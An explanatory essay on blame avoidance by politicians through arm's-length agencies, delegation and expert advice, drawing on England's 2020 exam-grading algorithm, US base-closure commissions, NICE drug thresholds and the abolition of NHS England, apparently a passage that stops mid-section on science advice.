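# Arm's-length agencies, expert committees and advisory panels as blame shields

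## Blame, accountability and the public bodies that can absorb blame

Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for what officeholders do to protect their standing when something has gone wrong, or might. One common way is to put another body between the politician and the decision. A government can hand a hard choice to an independent regulator or a central bank, or it can keep the choice and point to the experts who advised it. Either arrangement may act as a blame shield, meaning a body or procedure that reduces the blame reaching a politician, whether or not anyone set it up for that purpose. Governments also create such bodies for other reasons. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) gives two that have long mattered in the UK: some state functions need specialist expertise, and some need freedom from political pressure. Similar arrangements now exist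 for artificial intelligence, where government institutes test advanced systems and international panels of scientists advise on the risks.

### England's exam results in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 closed schools, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled England's GCSEs and A levels, the exams that pupils sit at about 16 and 18. More than a million students had been due to take them. In his *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* of 31 March (Williamson, 2020), he directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to base grades on schools' judgements and standardise them across schools. He also told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

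Ofqual designed a statistical model to do this. Its chair, Roger Taylor, explained the difficulty to MPs on 2 September, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them slip on the day in an ordinary year and get a B. A model that reproduces the ordinary year also has to give out 200 Bs, but to students who never sat the paper and who quite reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. When A-level results came out on 13 August, just under 40% of grades were lower than the ones schools had submitted. By 17 August, teachers' grades had replaced the model's. YouGov's *Do you think the UK government have handled the situation regarding pupils'* (2020) found that 75% of 2,384 adults polled that day thought the government had handled the matter badly.

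Williamson apologised to students. He also told the radio station LBC that Ofqual "didn't deliver", as Ward (2020) reported on 18 August in *Gavin Williamson says Ofqual 'didn't deliver' on exams*. The same day he repeatedly declined to express confidence in Ofqual's head, Sally Collier. Critics accused him of shifting the blame, but the next morning his department declared "full confidence" in the regulator, according to PoliticsHome's *Department for Education gives full backing to Ofqual over grade fiasco*. Collier resigned a week later. The day after that, the department announced the departure of its most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", according to ITV News' *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020). Williamson was still in office when he faced the MPs himself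 on 16 September.

Taylor and Williamson gave overlapping but different accounts of who had decided what. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual's first advice was to hold socially distanced exams, its second was to delay them, and its third was to use calculated grades, which the minister chose "without further consultation with Ofqual". Williamson replied, in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Accountability hearings* (2020), that Collier had made clear by 18 March that she did not think an exam season viable. He added that Ofqual saw only three of the 11 options in its paper as workable, and that calculated grades was one of them. Taylor accepted that the design of the algorithm was Ofqual's decision. Ofqual (2020) apologised in a written statement, reprinted in FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*, in which it wrote, "The blame lies with us collectively".

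This section distinguishes blame, responsibility and accountability, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. Blame means holding someone responsible for a harm that people see as avoidable. Responsibility covers what a person had the power or duty to do, and what they did. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Williamson was responsible for cancelling the exams and for the target distribution of grades, and Ofqual was responsible for the model. Both answered questions from the committee, but it could not dismiss a minister. Johnson could, but the people who left in August were officials.

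Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, follow the political scientist Christopher Hood in dividing blame into a perceived loss and a perceived responsibility for that loss. Without a clear culprit, people may be angry but have no one to blame. A politician under attack can therefore dispute the harm or dispute who was responsible for it. In August 2020, with distressed teenagers on the news, Williamson could hardly dispute the harm.

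### Why blame weighs more than credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians are motivated more by avoiding blame for unpopular actions than by claiming credit for the benefits they bring to voters. He attributed this to negativity bias, the tendency of voters to react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Well into the 1980s, most scholars of the US Congress had assumed that politicians mainly sought credit.

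Suppose a reform gives 60 voters £10 a week each and takes £10 a week each from 40 others. The gains total £600 and the losses £400, so the reform should be popular if voters weigh gains and losses equally. If they weigh a pound lost twice as heavily as a pound gained, the losses count as £800 and outweigh the gains. The minister then loses support despite leaving most people better off. A minister in that position may gain more from hiding their part in the losses than from advertising the gains. Weaver's list of strategies for avoiding blame includes keeping the issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, "passing the buck" and jumping on the bandwagon of whatever is popular.

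Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later distinguished two effects that the 1986 definition had covered with one term: loss aversion, the greater weight people put on losses, and negativity bias in the narrower sense, the greater attention they pay to bad news. Politicians show a similar tendency when they judge public servants. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to assign responsibility to bureaucrats, but only when the data indicated poor performance.

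It is less certain how much the bias affects actual voting. In welfare policy, governments lose support when they cut benefits but gain roughly as much when they expand them. Politicians also differ in how exposed they feel. Hinterleitner and Sager stress that the perceived threat sets off blame avoidance, so a government with a comfortable lead may carry out an unpopular policy without much worry. Weaver's argument still holds in a weaker form despite both points. It requires only that politicians, whatever else they care about, deal with blame first, because "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed."

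### Hood's three strategies

Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three kinds, according to what the politician changes.

Presentational strategies use excuses, spin or a low profile to change what the public sees or how it interprets events. Johnson, for example, blamed a "mutant algorithm", as if the software had gone wrong by itself, although ministers had set its aim and Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 versions before choosing one.

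An agency strategy changes who is formally responsible. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officeholders who must decide whether to grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals, and who often rely on expert commissions to back them up. The officeholder still bears the political responsibility, but can point to an expert opinion if a released prisoner reoffends.

Policy strategies change the content of a decision so that there is less to blame anyone for. For example, a law that ties a benefit to inflation spares ministers from setting the level every year. This protection depends on politicians' willingness to leave the formula alone, and Weaver notes that Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts before elections. Because politicians can suspend such formulas, they remain partly answerable for keeping them in place.

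Hood sees some good in this, because officials who blame each other can help to establish who was responsible. The exam hearings did so to some extent. Williamson's complaint about Ofqual gave Taylor more reason to set out in public which decisions the minister had taken.

### Before and after the controversy

Timing limits which of these strategies a politician can use. Hinterleitner and Sager separate anticipatory blame avoidance, which prepares for trouble, from reactive blame avoidance, which fights it in public. In their model, an event becomes a public controversy with probability *p*, and the officeholder then loses something, such as a job or reputation, with probability *q*. The officeholder's initial risk of such a loss is *p* × *q*. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, the risk is 0.2, and halving either probability reduces it to 0.1.

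Policy strategies mainly lower *p*. Delegation, which means giving another body the power to take a decision, makes it easier to lower *q* later, because politicians can point to that body when controversy comes. Once the controversy has begun, they can no longer lower *p*. Creating a new independent body at that stage takes too long and looks too convenient, so politicians instead justify themselves, launch an inquiry, promise reform or demote a subordinate. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) studied this reactive phase in two earlier exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002, to test whether officeholders' responses follow a sequence of stages.

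A minister who delegates a decision to avoid later blame also gives up the credit if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more delegation in fields where things often go wrong and voters rarely give credit for success.

Williamson's case mixes the two phases. Ofqual had been a separate department for about a decade, so he did not have to create a body that could take the blame, and his remarks on LBC were purely reactive. But he had been closely involved, and the model allows for the fact that such a politician cannot easily step back. Taylor told MPs that on Saturday 15 August the minister's office had approved Ofqual's rules for appeals based on mock exams, and that Williamson telephoned that evening to ask the board to reconsider them. The board met at about 10pm. Asked whether he had told Ofqual to take the rules off its website, Williamson answered "No", but he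 agreed that he had wanted them widened.

### Two questions about any public body

Whether a body can absorb blame depends a good deal on whether it can make decisions and how far it is from the minister. A politician can say that a body with decision-making power made the choice, but can say at most that an advisory body recommended it. The body's distance from the minister affects whether people believe such claims. An arm's-length body is a public body with its own leadership that no minister runs day to day. An advisory body is a committee or panel that recommends or informs but cannot decide. A non-regulatory institute is a public technical body that tests, measures or researches but cannot permit, forbid or fine.

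| Body | Can it decide? | Distance from the minister | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, within its statute | Far: own board and legal duties | Ofqual |
| Advisory committee | No | Varies: often outside experts, but the minister frames the question | Expert commission on early parole |
| Non-regulatory institute | No, beyond its own testing and research | Varies: can sit inside a department | UK AI Security Institute |
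| Commission of inquiry | No: it finds facts and recommends | Far once at work, though a minister may choose its head | Review of the Information Commission |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. It is part of the government and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The inquiry in the table dates from 26 November 2026, when the UK's digital and culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to examine the data protection regulator (Nandy 2026, *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*). The regulator's former head had resigned after an investigation upheld several allegations about his conduct. Monaghan will work independently of Nandy's department and the regulator. Her remit includes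 the relationship between the two, so her findings could also concern the department that appointed her.

Real bodies do not always fit into one row. The US commissions on closing military bases only made recommendations, but these took effect unless Congress voted to reject the whole list, which is very close to deciding. Ofqual was less free than its row suggests. Williamson, the minister, told a parliamentary committee that Ofqual was "more answerable to you than they are to me" and need only have regard to his directions. Taylor said it had to carry out the minister's policy unless that policy directly contradicted its legal duties. Williamson's account implies that Ofqual could have refused. If Taylor's is right, it mostly could not, and more of the responsibility stays with the minister.

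A government that moves a decision elsewhere can move accountability with it. In the Cabinet Office's *Rewiring the State* (2026), the UK government plans to shift power, funding and accountability together from Whitehall to local leaders.

### Motive, effect and ownership

Arguments about blame shields tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that politicians created a body to deflect blame, that the body does deflect it, and that nobody is accountable for the resulting decision.

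Motive is the hardest thing to establish. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that politicians can use structures that were already there, so showing that a complicated division of powers lowers the blame on ministers does not show that anyone designed it to. Also, where advance protection works very well, no controversy breaks out and researchers have nothing to observe. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy fields with high and low blame risk, or tracing an institution back to the choices that produced it. Ofqual's existence in 2020 is not evidence of a plan to hide behind it, and Williamson himself said its purpose was to safeguard standards.

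The effect of a body as a blame shield is the difference between the blame that reached the politician and the blame that would have done so without it. The YouGov figure does not measure this difference, because there is no comparable poll for a case in which the minister calculated the grades himself. It does show that the government was judged badly despite a regulator's involvement. Sometimes an attempt to pass on blame makes matters worse and the blame returns to the politician who tried it, which is known as blame reversion. The exam case shows some signs of this. Within a day of Williamson's remarks, his department was defending Ofqual, and the Institute for Government's *Gavin Williamson should go too* argued that only politicians could have made the decisive misjudgements.

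A decision has an owner when an identifiable person has the authority to make it, must give the reasons for it and can face consequences. Ownership is separate from blame, since a minister may escape all blame for a decision that someone else clearly owns, or take the blame for one that nobody owns. Sinéad O'Sullivan (2026) makes a version of this point against Ireland's health minister in *The buck for this dysfunctional health system stops with Jennifer Carroll MacNeill*. She argues that the country habitually blames individuals for public-sector crises when the failure lies in the design of its institutions, and that ministers are responsible for that design.

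By this test, England's exam grades had owners. Williamson had the authority to cancel the exams, Ofqual had the authority to design the model, and both had to give reasons in public. It is less clear who owned the decision to abandon the model over the weekend of 15 August. Taylor said that Ofqual's board took it, but also that a change of policy on grounds of public confidence needed ministers' agreement. The department described it as a decision "they took" and "one that we agreed with". The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, suggested to Taylor that there was perhaps no single clear authority making the final decision.

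## Handing an unpopular decision to an independent body

Williamson tried to pass some of the blame to an existing regulator. A politician who instead sets up a new body, or gives an old one new powers, must accept beforehand that it may make choices the politician dislikes and will take a share of the credit for popular ones. The American political scientist Morris Fiorina worked out when delegating on these terms makes sense for someone who wants to be re-elected. He wanted to know why the US Congress so often sets up an agency to regulate an industry instead of writing a detailed law and letting the courts enforce it.

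### Fiorina's model

Fiorina (1981), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, reviewed existing explanations for why legislators leave regulation to agencies. In these accounts, some legislators sincerely think agencies do the job better, some hold a political philosophy that favours administrators, and some cannot foresee how a regulation will work. Others want to avoid the costs, "political and otherwise", of regulating directly. In the 1982 journal version, he explained how this last motive would work.

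A legislator who votes for a precise law gets all the credit and blame for it. When an agency enforces the rules, voters direct some of both at the agency. Let *B* be the credit a policy earns legislators who decide it themselves, and *C* the blame. After delegation, a share *s* of the credit and a share *t* of the blame still reach them. Deciding is worth *B* − *C* to them and delegating is worth *sB* − *tC*, so they gain by delegating when the blame they shed, (1 − *t*)*C*, is greater than the credit they give up, (1 − *s*)*B*.

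As an invented example, suppose legislators who delegate a decision still receive half the credit and 30% of the blame. If a policy would bring them 6 units of credit and 10 of blame, deciding it themselves gives them a net of −4. Delegating gives them 3 of each, a net of 0, so they delegate. If the policy would instead bring 10 units of credit and 6 of blame, they keep the decision, because deciding gives them a net of 4 and delegating only 3.2 (5 minus 1.8).

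On the same assumptions, even a mildly popular policy can be worth delegating. If its benefit is 10 and its cost is 8, legislators gain 2 by deciding it themselves and 2.6 by delegating it. Delegating the unpopular policy only brings them to 0, the same as doing nothing, so they need some other reason to act, such as a saving for taxpayers or a problem that voters expect them to deal with.

How much credit and blame legislators keep when they delegate also depends on which voters are organised. A trade association that gains from a regulation knows which legislators to thank, even if an agency issued it. Consumers who each pay a little more are less likely to trace the cost back to Congress. Legislators who delegate therefore keep most of the credit and avoid most of the blame when the winners are organised and the losers are scattered. In the opposite case, they do better with a precise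 law, because the losers will hold them responsible anyway and the winners need a clear sign of whom to thank. Legislators can also earn some credit after they delegate by helping constituents who have trouble with the agency.

Fiorina drew no firm conclusions and thought most of the explanations were compatible. But he was suspicious of the usual excuses that modern problems are too complex and legislators are too busy. He thought politicians find the time when they have an incentive.

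### Whether voters see through it

The obvious objection is that voters can work out who created the agency and who could overrule it. If they do, *t* rises towards 1 and delegation no longer benefits legislators. Voters might even blame them for delegating.

In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model a politician who either sets policy directly or leaves it to an expert official, and who weighs how voters will react to that choice. They found conditions under which delegation gives the politician some plausible deniability. A politician who only wanted good policy would also sometimes delegate, to make use of the official's expertise, so voters who see the delegation cannot be sure of the reason for it. By the same reasoning, delegation should protect the politician least when the official knows nothing that the politician does not. Researchers have since used experiments to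 test how real voters respond.

Some leaders hire people for other work and decide to blame them only after something goes wrong. Mitchell, in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck*, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that switched on a car's pollution controls only during emissions tests. After an environmental group exposed the software, the company's American head told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible.

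### Expertise and commitment

Expertise and credible commitment also explain many of the same decisions to delegate. Legislators cannot assess every drug or set every safety standard, so they give the job to people who can. Credible commitment matters when a government promises low inflation but may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Investors who expect this will not believe the promise. The government can make it easier to believe by letting a central bank set the rate without ministers being able to overrule it.

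According to Postell (2023), much of the literature attributes delegation only to legislators' lack of expertise and their wish to take credit while passing on the costs, which is an incomplete explanation. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) give a broader account, in which Congress chooses between two flawed ways of making policy. Its committees tend to trade favours until every member's local interest is in the bill, most notoriously in the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. An agency avoids some of that but may pursue its own goals. Legislators therefore delegate until the risks on the two sides balance, and rarely without limits. They delegate most in fields where Congress legislates badly, and Epstein and O'Halloran give base closures as an example.

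Their opponents include the legal scholar David Schoenbrod, who argued that delegation cuts the link between a legislator's vote and the law. Both sides can explain why Congress delegates something unpopular. Telling the motives apart requires looking at which tasks politicians delegate, which powers they keep, and what they do when they are blamed anyway.

| Motive | Tasks they give away | Powers they keep | Response when blame returns |
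|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical ones, popular or not | The goals, and a right to correct bad work | Replace or improve the experts |
| Credible commitment | Those where they would be tempted to break a promise | As few as possible | Hold firm, because giving way ruins the promise |
| Blame avoidance | Those that impose visible losses | Those that earn credit | Take the power back or find another delegate |

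These signs can be hard to read. In US laws from 1947 to 1992, Lavertu found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation much better than measures of conflict between Congress and the president did. Attention makes a mistake more damaging to a politician, but it also raises the demand for competent policy. Retained powers can also mislead. Epstein and O'Halloran recount an argument by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran that a Congress which never punishes an agency may have either no control over it or complete control, since an agency that fears punishment will avoid provoking it. The most informative evidence comes from times when politicians and their delegate want different things.

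### Closing military bases

Closing a military base saves the whole country money but takes jobs and spending away from one area. According to Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015), Congress made closures even harder in 1977 with a law restricting the Pentagon's ability to shed surplus sites. Several attempts to relax the law failed in the 1980s before Congress accepted an independent commission, settling the terms shortly before the 1988 election. Congress extended the arrangement in the *Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990*, whose stated purpose was "a fair process" leading to timely closures.

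The Base Realignment and Closure Commission, known as BRAC, works in rounds. Two reports by Congress's own research service, Congressional Research Service (2005) and Congressional Research Service (2019), set out the procedure:

1. The defense secretary draws up a list of bases to close or reorganise, using set criteria and a plan of the forces the country will need.
2. The commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, tours bases and holds public hearings. It can change the list where the secretary departed from the plan or the criteria, but has to explain each change.
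3. The president accepts the commission's list as a whole or sends it back for further work.
4. If the president accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject the entire list by joint resolution. It cannot strike off a single base.
5. If Congress does not reject the list, the closures go ahead. The Defense Department must start them within two years and finish within six.

In the 2005 round, the commission reported on 8 September and President George W. Bush accepted the list a week later. The House of Representatives then voted 324 to 85 against rejecting it. Officials estimated that the five rounds held by 2014 together saved the Pentagon $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon must follow lengthy process to shutter bases, cut excess military infrastructure* (2014).

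An invented example shows why the all-or-nothing rule matters. Suppose each of 100 districts has one surplus base. Closing a base costs its district 30 and saves taxpayers 100, or 1 per district. If all the bases close, each district gains 100 and loses 30, leaving it 70 better off. But a legislator who gets the local base taken off the list saves the district 30 and gives up only 1. Every legislator has the same reason to try, and if they all succeed, no bases close. When Congress can only accept or reject the whole list, legislators can't remove individual bases.

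On this account, legislators bind each other to a decision and do not have to deceive anyone. But some districts lose a base and others lose nothing, so blame still matters to the members whose districts lose one. The procedure also helps these members, who can testify at the hearings, vote against the list, lose, and tell their voters that they fought. The political risk comes from defeating the whole package, and *BRAC History*, an article in the *Journal of Defense Communities*, treats that risk as part of the design.

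Delegation can reduce blame even when voters see through it. People in a town with a military base may know that Congress created the closure commission, but they still have less reason to blame their representative for a closure, because the representative gave up the power to prevent it. A minister who secretly influences a regulator and then points to its independence is much less protected, since one leaked letter can reveal the influence.

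The commission's main contribution was its independence, not its expertise. The Pentagon knew its own bases best and produced the first list, but Congress had restricted its freedom to act on that knowledge. *BRAC History* describes the rule as a compromise that both branches of government could accept, meant to protect the commission from "political interference and favoritism." A legislator might reasonably fear that a president would choose bases in opponents' districts, so some of the protection was against the executive rather than voters.

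Congress also never gave the commission a standing right to close bases. The 1990 Act authorised three rounds, in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and the 2005 round needed new legislation. After 2005, Congress repeatedly turned down the Pentagon's requests for another round. If the commission had removed nearly all the blame, members would have had little to fear from using it again.

### NICE and the price of a year of life

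The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for a medicine. Like the base closure commission, NICE formally makes recommendations but has much of the power of a decision-maker, because the NHS normally has to fund a treatment that NICE recommends through its main appraisal process.

NICE compares medicines by cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of perfect health, or an equivalent mix of longer life and better health. NICE explains that for about two decades, a medicine typically had to cost no more than an extra £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added compared with existing care. A drug that costs £66,000 more than current treatment and adds two and a half years at 80% of full health gives 2 QALYs at £33,000 each, which would usually have been too expensive.

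Refusing such a drug means telling identifiable patients that the state will not pay for something that might extend their lives, while the patients who benefit from the money instead cannot be identified. A minister would gain little from making these decisions and has an obvious reason to leave them to an independent committee. The decisions also require clinical and economic expertise, so the existence of NICE does not show whether ministers wanted that expertise or wanted to avoid blame. The way they treated its refusals is better evidence of their motives.

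The Conservatives promised in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that patients could not get. From April 2011 the coalition government set aside £200 million a year for a Cancer Drugs Fund, which covered drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet assessed. Ministers left NICE's role and its refusals in place and paid for exceptions from a separate budget, for which they could claim the credit. This is close to the division of credit and blame that Fiorina's model would predict. It also indicates that NICE was an imperfect shield, because ministers would hardly have needed the fund if patients had blamed only NICE.

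The expertise account doesn't explain the fund well, since the fund paid for drugs that the government's own experts considered poor value. It better explains the fund's replacement. After the fund overspent, the health service replaced it in 2016 with one that depends on NICE's advice. NICE can now recommend temporary funding for a promising cancer drug while researchers gather more evidence, and then decides whether the drug merits permanent funding.

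In December 2025 ministers moved to take control of the threshold itself. A medicines agreement with the United States, announced at the start of the month, included a higher threshold. The health secretary had no legal power to impose one, as a minister acknowledged in a written answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026). On 9 December the government opened a five-week consultation on giving the health secretary that power, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026).

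The amended regulations came into force on 24 March 2026. They let ministers direct NICE on its standard threshold and remove NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from such a direction (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Respondents broadly opposed the loss of consultation. The department replied that consultation would make no sense because the threshold was "a decision for the elected government" (quoted in *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026).

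The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applies it to new and ongoing appraisals. The invented drug at £33,000 per QALY would fall within it. The Office of Health Economics' *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* notes that this is the first increase in 20 years and cites NICE's estimate that the change will lead to three to five more recommended medicines a year.

NICE did not oppose the principle, writing that it is right for the elected government to decide overall spending in a health service funded by general taxation. This fits a simple version of the expertise account, in which ministers decide how much public money a year of healthy life is worth and specialists judge how much health a drug provides. NICE's independent committees still decide on individual drugs.

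However, blame avoidance would produce the same division, since ministers took the power to set the threshold, which allowed them to announce more medicines, and left the committees to refuse individual drugs. But setting the threshold also exposes ministers to blame, which counts against this reading. A patient whose drug costs £36,000 per QALY can ask the health secretary why the limit is £35,000, which was harder when NICE chose it. In its impact assessment, the Department of Health and Social Care gives "democratic control and accountability" as the aim and states that ministers may lower the threshold as well as raise it. A decision to lower it would be a much better test of the motive, because ministers would then be using the new power to take blame.

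The change is hardest to reconcile with credible commitment. A threshold that stays the same for 20 years lets drug companies and patients predict how NICE will judge a medicine. Once a minister can change it by direction, and has done so after a trade negotiation, companies have more reason to lobby the minister.

### Abolishing NHS England

In March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the health secretary, Wes Streeting, announced that they would abolish NHS England, the arm's-length body that runs the health service from day to day, and bring its work into the Department of Health and Social Care. Ministers should be reluctant to make such a change if delegation protects them from blame.

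Ministers gave accountability as a main reason. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet for the legislation, *Health Bill* (2026), reports local leaders' complaints that "2 centres" issued conflicting instructions and diluted democratic accountability. It adds that the public rightly expects to hold politicians directly to account for the service. In a committee debate in June 2026, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1*, the government called creating an arm's-length body of this size "a mistake". Ministers also wanted to cut bureaucracy and spend the savings on care.

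This is consistent with Fiorina's model. The earlier policy had a benefit of 6 and a cost of 10. Suppose voters hold ministers responsible for hospital waiting times whoever runs the hospitals, so that 90% of the blame still reaches them. Delegating is now worth 3 − 9, or −6, which is worse than the −4 they would get from deciding, so they may as well have the power themselves. Starmer and Streeting could also blame the structure they had inherited, which a Conservative-led government had set up under a 2012 law. They could therefore have made the same announcement because they wanted to be accountable or because they had noticed that delegating did not protect them from blame.

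The bill's contents support the government's stated reason better than the language about democracy in its speeches does. Nuffield Trust's *What's in the Bill?* (2026) explains that ministers would gain powers to direct the local boards that buy care, dismiss hospital trust staff and limit spending. These powers earn little credit, and a health secretary who holds them will find it harder to say that somebody else decided.

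The government's conduct after the announcement fits that reason less well. In *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?*, Hoddinott reports that NHS England staff told him Starmer's government stopped making substantive decisions soon afterwards. Leaders in the department and NHS England were deadlocked because the department wanted to absorb everything, while NHS England's leaders wanted to keep operations at some distance from politicians. NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, warned that the service would "grind to a halt" without some operational independence. Hoddinott thinks there is no right answer and that the NHS has swung between the two positions throughout its history. But he thought it would be wrong to stop the abolition at that point, because the government had already merged teams and made staff redundant.

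There are also practical reasons for caution. The Nuffield Trust accepts that the two organisations duplicated work, but notes that past reorganisations have often disappointed and that political control by governments with changing priorities has been linked to problems. The King's Fund (2026), another health think tank, says the bill's effects on accountability and local autonomy are significant enough to need careful scrutiny.

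Andy Burnham's government has continued with the plan to abolish NHS England, which it inherited from Starmer's. The bill was due to resume its passage in the House of Lords on 13 October 2026 (Collis, 2026, *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*), and The Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026) for the committee stage on 26 October. NHS England therefore still exists, and the government's target for abolishing it is April 2027. The plan is hard to reconcile with Burnham's wish to devolve power, because it moves control of the health service to Whitehall. If he later passes some of that control to mayors, ministers will have new delegates to share the blame.

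### The wider review, and 2010

In April 2025, a month after the NHS England announcement, the Cabinet Office told departments to justify every arm's-length body they had. Ministers would close or merge any that departments could not justify, or bring their work into a department. The review's principles included that ministers should, as far as possible, take nationally important policy decisions themselves, but it allowed for bodies that needed independence to regulate or advise. Within weeks the government announced that the tax authority would absorb the Valuation Office Agency, which values property for tax. A separate review by Penny Dash led to plans, included in the Health Bill, to simplify what the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill equality impact assessments summary* calls a "confusing landscape" of health bodies.

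In 2010, David Cameron's coalition government reviewed 901 public bodies and announced in October that it would abolish 192 of them. To stay at arm's length, a body had to perform a technical function, need political impartiality, or need independence to establish facts. The political scientists Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair later argued that governments face different incentives when they reorganise many bodies at once than when they change them one at a time, and that mass reorganisations are largely about accountability. Their study of the 2010 decisions supported this theory.

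Their argument fits 2025 quite well, since both governments justified the exercise by saying that elected politicians should answer for more, but this does not mean that either wanted to answer for everything. Within three years of announcing its cull, the coalition had handed the running of the NHS, one of the largest and most exposed jobs in British government, to the body that became NHS England. The coalition said it wanted to protect the service from political micromanagement, which is a commitment argument. But a blame avoider would also take back many small bodies and hand over the health service.

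Burnham's government has so far made one notable exception by keeping the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines failures in patient care, independent. Ministers had planned to move its work into the health regulator, but on 22 October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to show that the body would keep its existing legal status. Its investigations can cover decisions made in the department, which gives ministers a reason to want it less independent, so blame avoidance alone would not predict this choice.

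## Keeping the decision and citing expert advice

Ministers risk much less by asking a committee for advice than by delegating the decision to it, because they can reject the advice or ask again instead of being bound by the answer. The committee can still take some of the blame, even though it doesn't make the decision, because people judge a decision partly by how the minister reached it. A health secretary who approves a harmful drug looks unlucky if experts recommended it and reckless if they advised against it.

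Fiorina's model of delegation can be extended to ministers who take advice but announce the decision themselves. They keep all the credit, so they gain if their share of the blame falls even slightly. Suppose advice reduces that share to 80%. A policy that brings 10 units of credit and 6 of blame is then worth 5.2 to them (10 minus 4.8), compared with 4 if they decide without advice and 3.2 if they delegate. A policy that brings 6 of credit and 10 of blame is worth −2, which is better than the −4 from deciding without advice but worse than the 0 from delegating. With these invented numbers, ministers would seek advice on popular choices that might go wrong and delegate choices that are sure to make people angry.

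### Choosing the question, the members and the moment

A minister first influences advice by choosing the question. If the minister asks whether there is any evidence that a food harms people, a committee may have to say no only because nobody has studied the food for long. The same scientists may have to say they don't know if the minister asks whether the food is safe.

Ministers or their officials usually choose the members as well. Two equally qualified scientists can disagree about how much evidence justifies a precaution, and someone who knows the field can often predict which way each will lean. A minister who consults a committee before deciding may learn from it, but one who has already decided in private can only gain support. While the committee is at work, the minister can answer awkward questions by saying that experts are looking into it.

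The committee's report will probably mix facts with judgements about what to do. Suppose its members think there is a 1% chance that a cattle disease can infect people, and expect 20,000 deaths if it can, which makes 200 expected deaths. If removing the riskiest parts of each carcass would prevent them all for £20 million, that is £100,000 per expected death prevented, which many governments would consider cheap. Yet the committee could truthfully write that human infection is very unlikely. A minister who repeats only that phrase, and adds that no more precautions are needed, has decided how much risk is acceptable and presented the decision as a scientific finding.

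If people later fall ill, the minister can cite the report. Critics then have to argue with scientists as well as a politician, and few have the training to do it.

### Wanting to know and wanting support

A minister can take all these steps in good faith. Someone has to choose the question and the committee's members, and most ministers know little about cattle diseases or vaccines. Citing the advice afterwards is also honest if the minister changed course because of it.

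Boswell (2008), in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, distinguished this problem-solving use of expertise, which she called instrumental, from two symbolic ones. An organisation may draw on experts to look competent, which strengthens its claim to money or to control over a policy area (the legitimising function). It may also use them to back a position it already holds in a political dispute (the substantiating function).

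She applied the theory to immigration policy. An interior ministry, for example, uses research instrumentally if it commissions a forecast of arrivals and plans school places accordingly. The use is legitimising if the ministry publicises its research unit mainly to show that the interior ministry, and not the employment ministry, should run immigration policy. The use is substantiating if the ministry already wants a cap on arrivals and looks for a study to defend the cap.

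One report can serve all these purposes at once, so its existence reveals little about why anyone wanted it. A better test is whether different advice would have led to a different decision. A minister who wanted only a reputation for competence would have published almost any respectable report, while one who wanted support would have shelved an unhelpful one. Outsiders rarely see the advice that ministers would have ignored, but they can check whether ministers report the experts' doubts as well as their conclusions, and whether ministers admit which part of the decision they made themselves.

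### Where the science stops

Separating the experts' part in a decision from the minister's requires a line between science and policy. Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, examined how people draw it in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise US regulators. She argued that scientists, officials, companies and courts negotiate the line rather than discover it, and that each has an interest in the result. She called this "boundary work", a term she took from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn.

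Cancer risk from chemicals, one of the fields she studied, shows why the line can move. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 10% of rats at a high dose, and people take in a thousandth of that dose. Testing such a small dose would take an impractical number of rats, so the regulator has to assume how risk changes with dose, and the high-dose data fit at least two assumptions. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, one person in 10,000 will get a tumour, or 5,000 in an exposed population of 50 million. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, the number may be zero.

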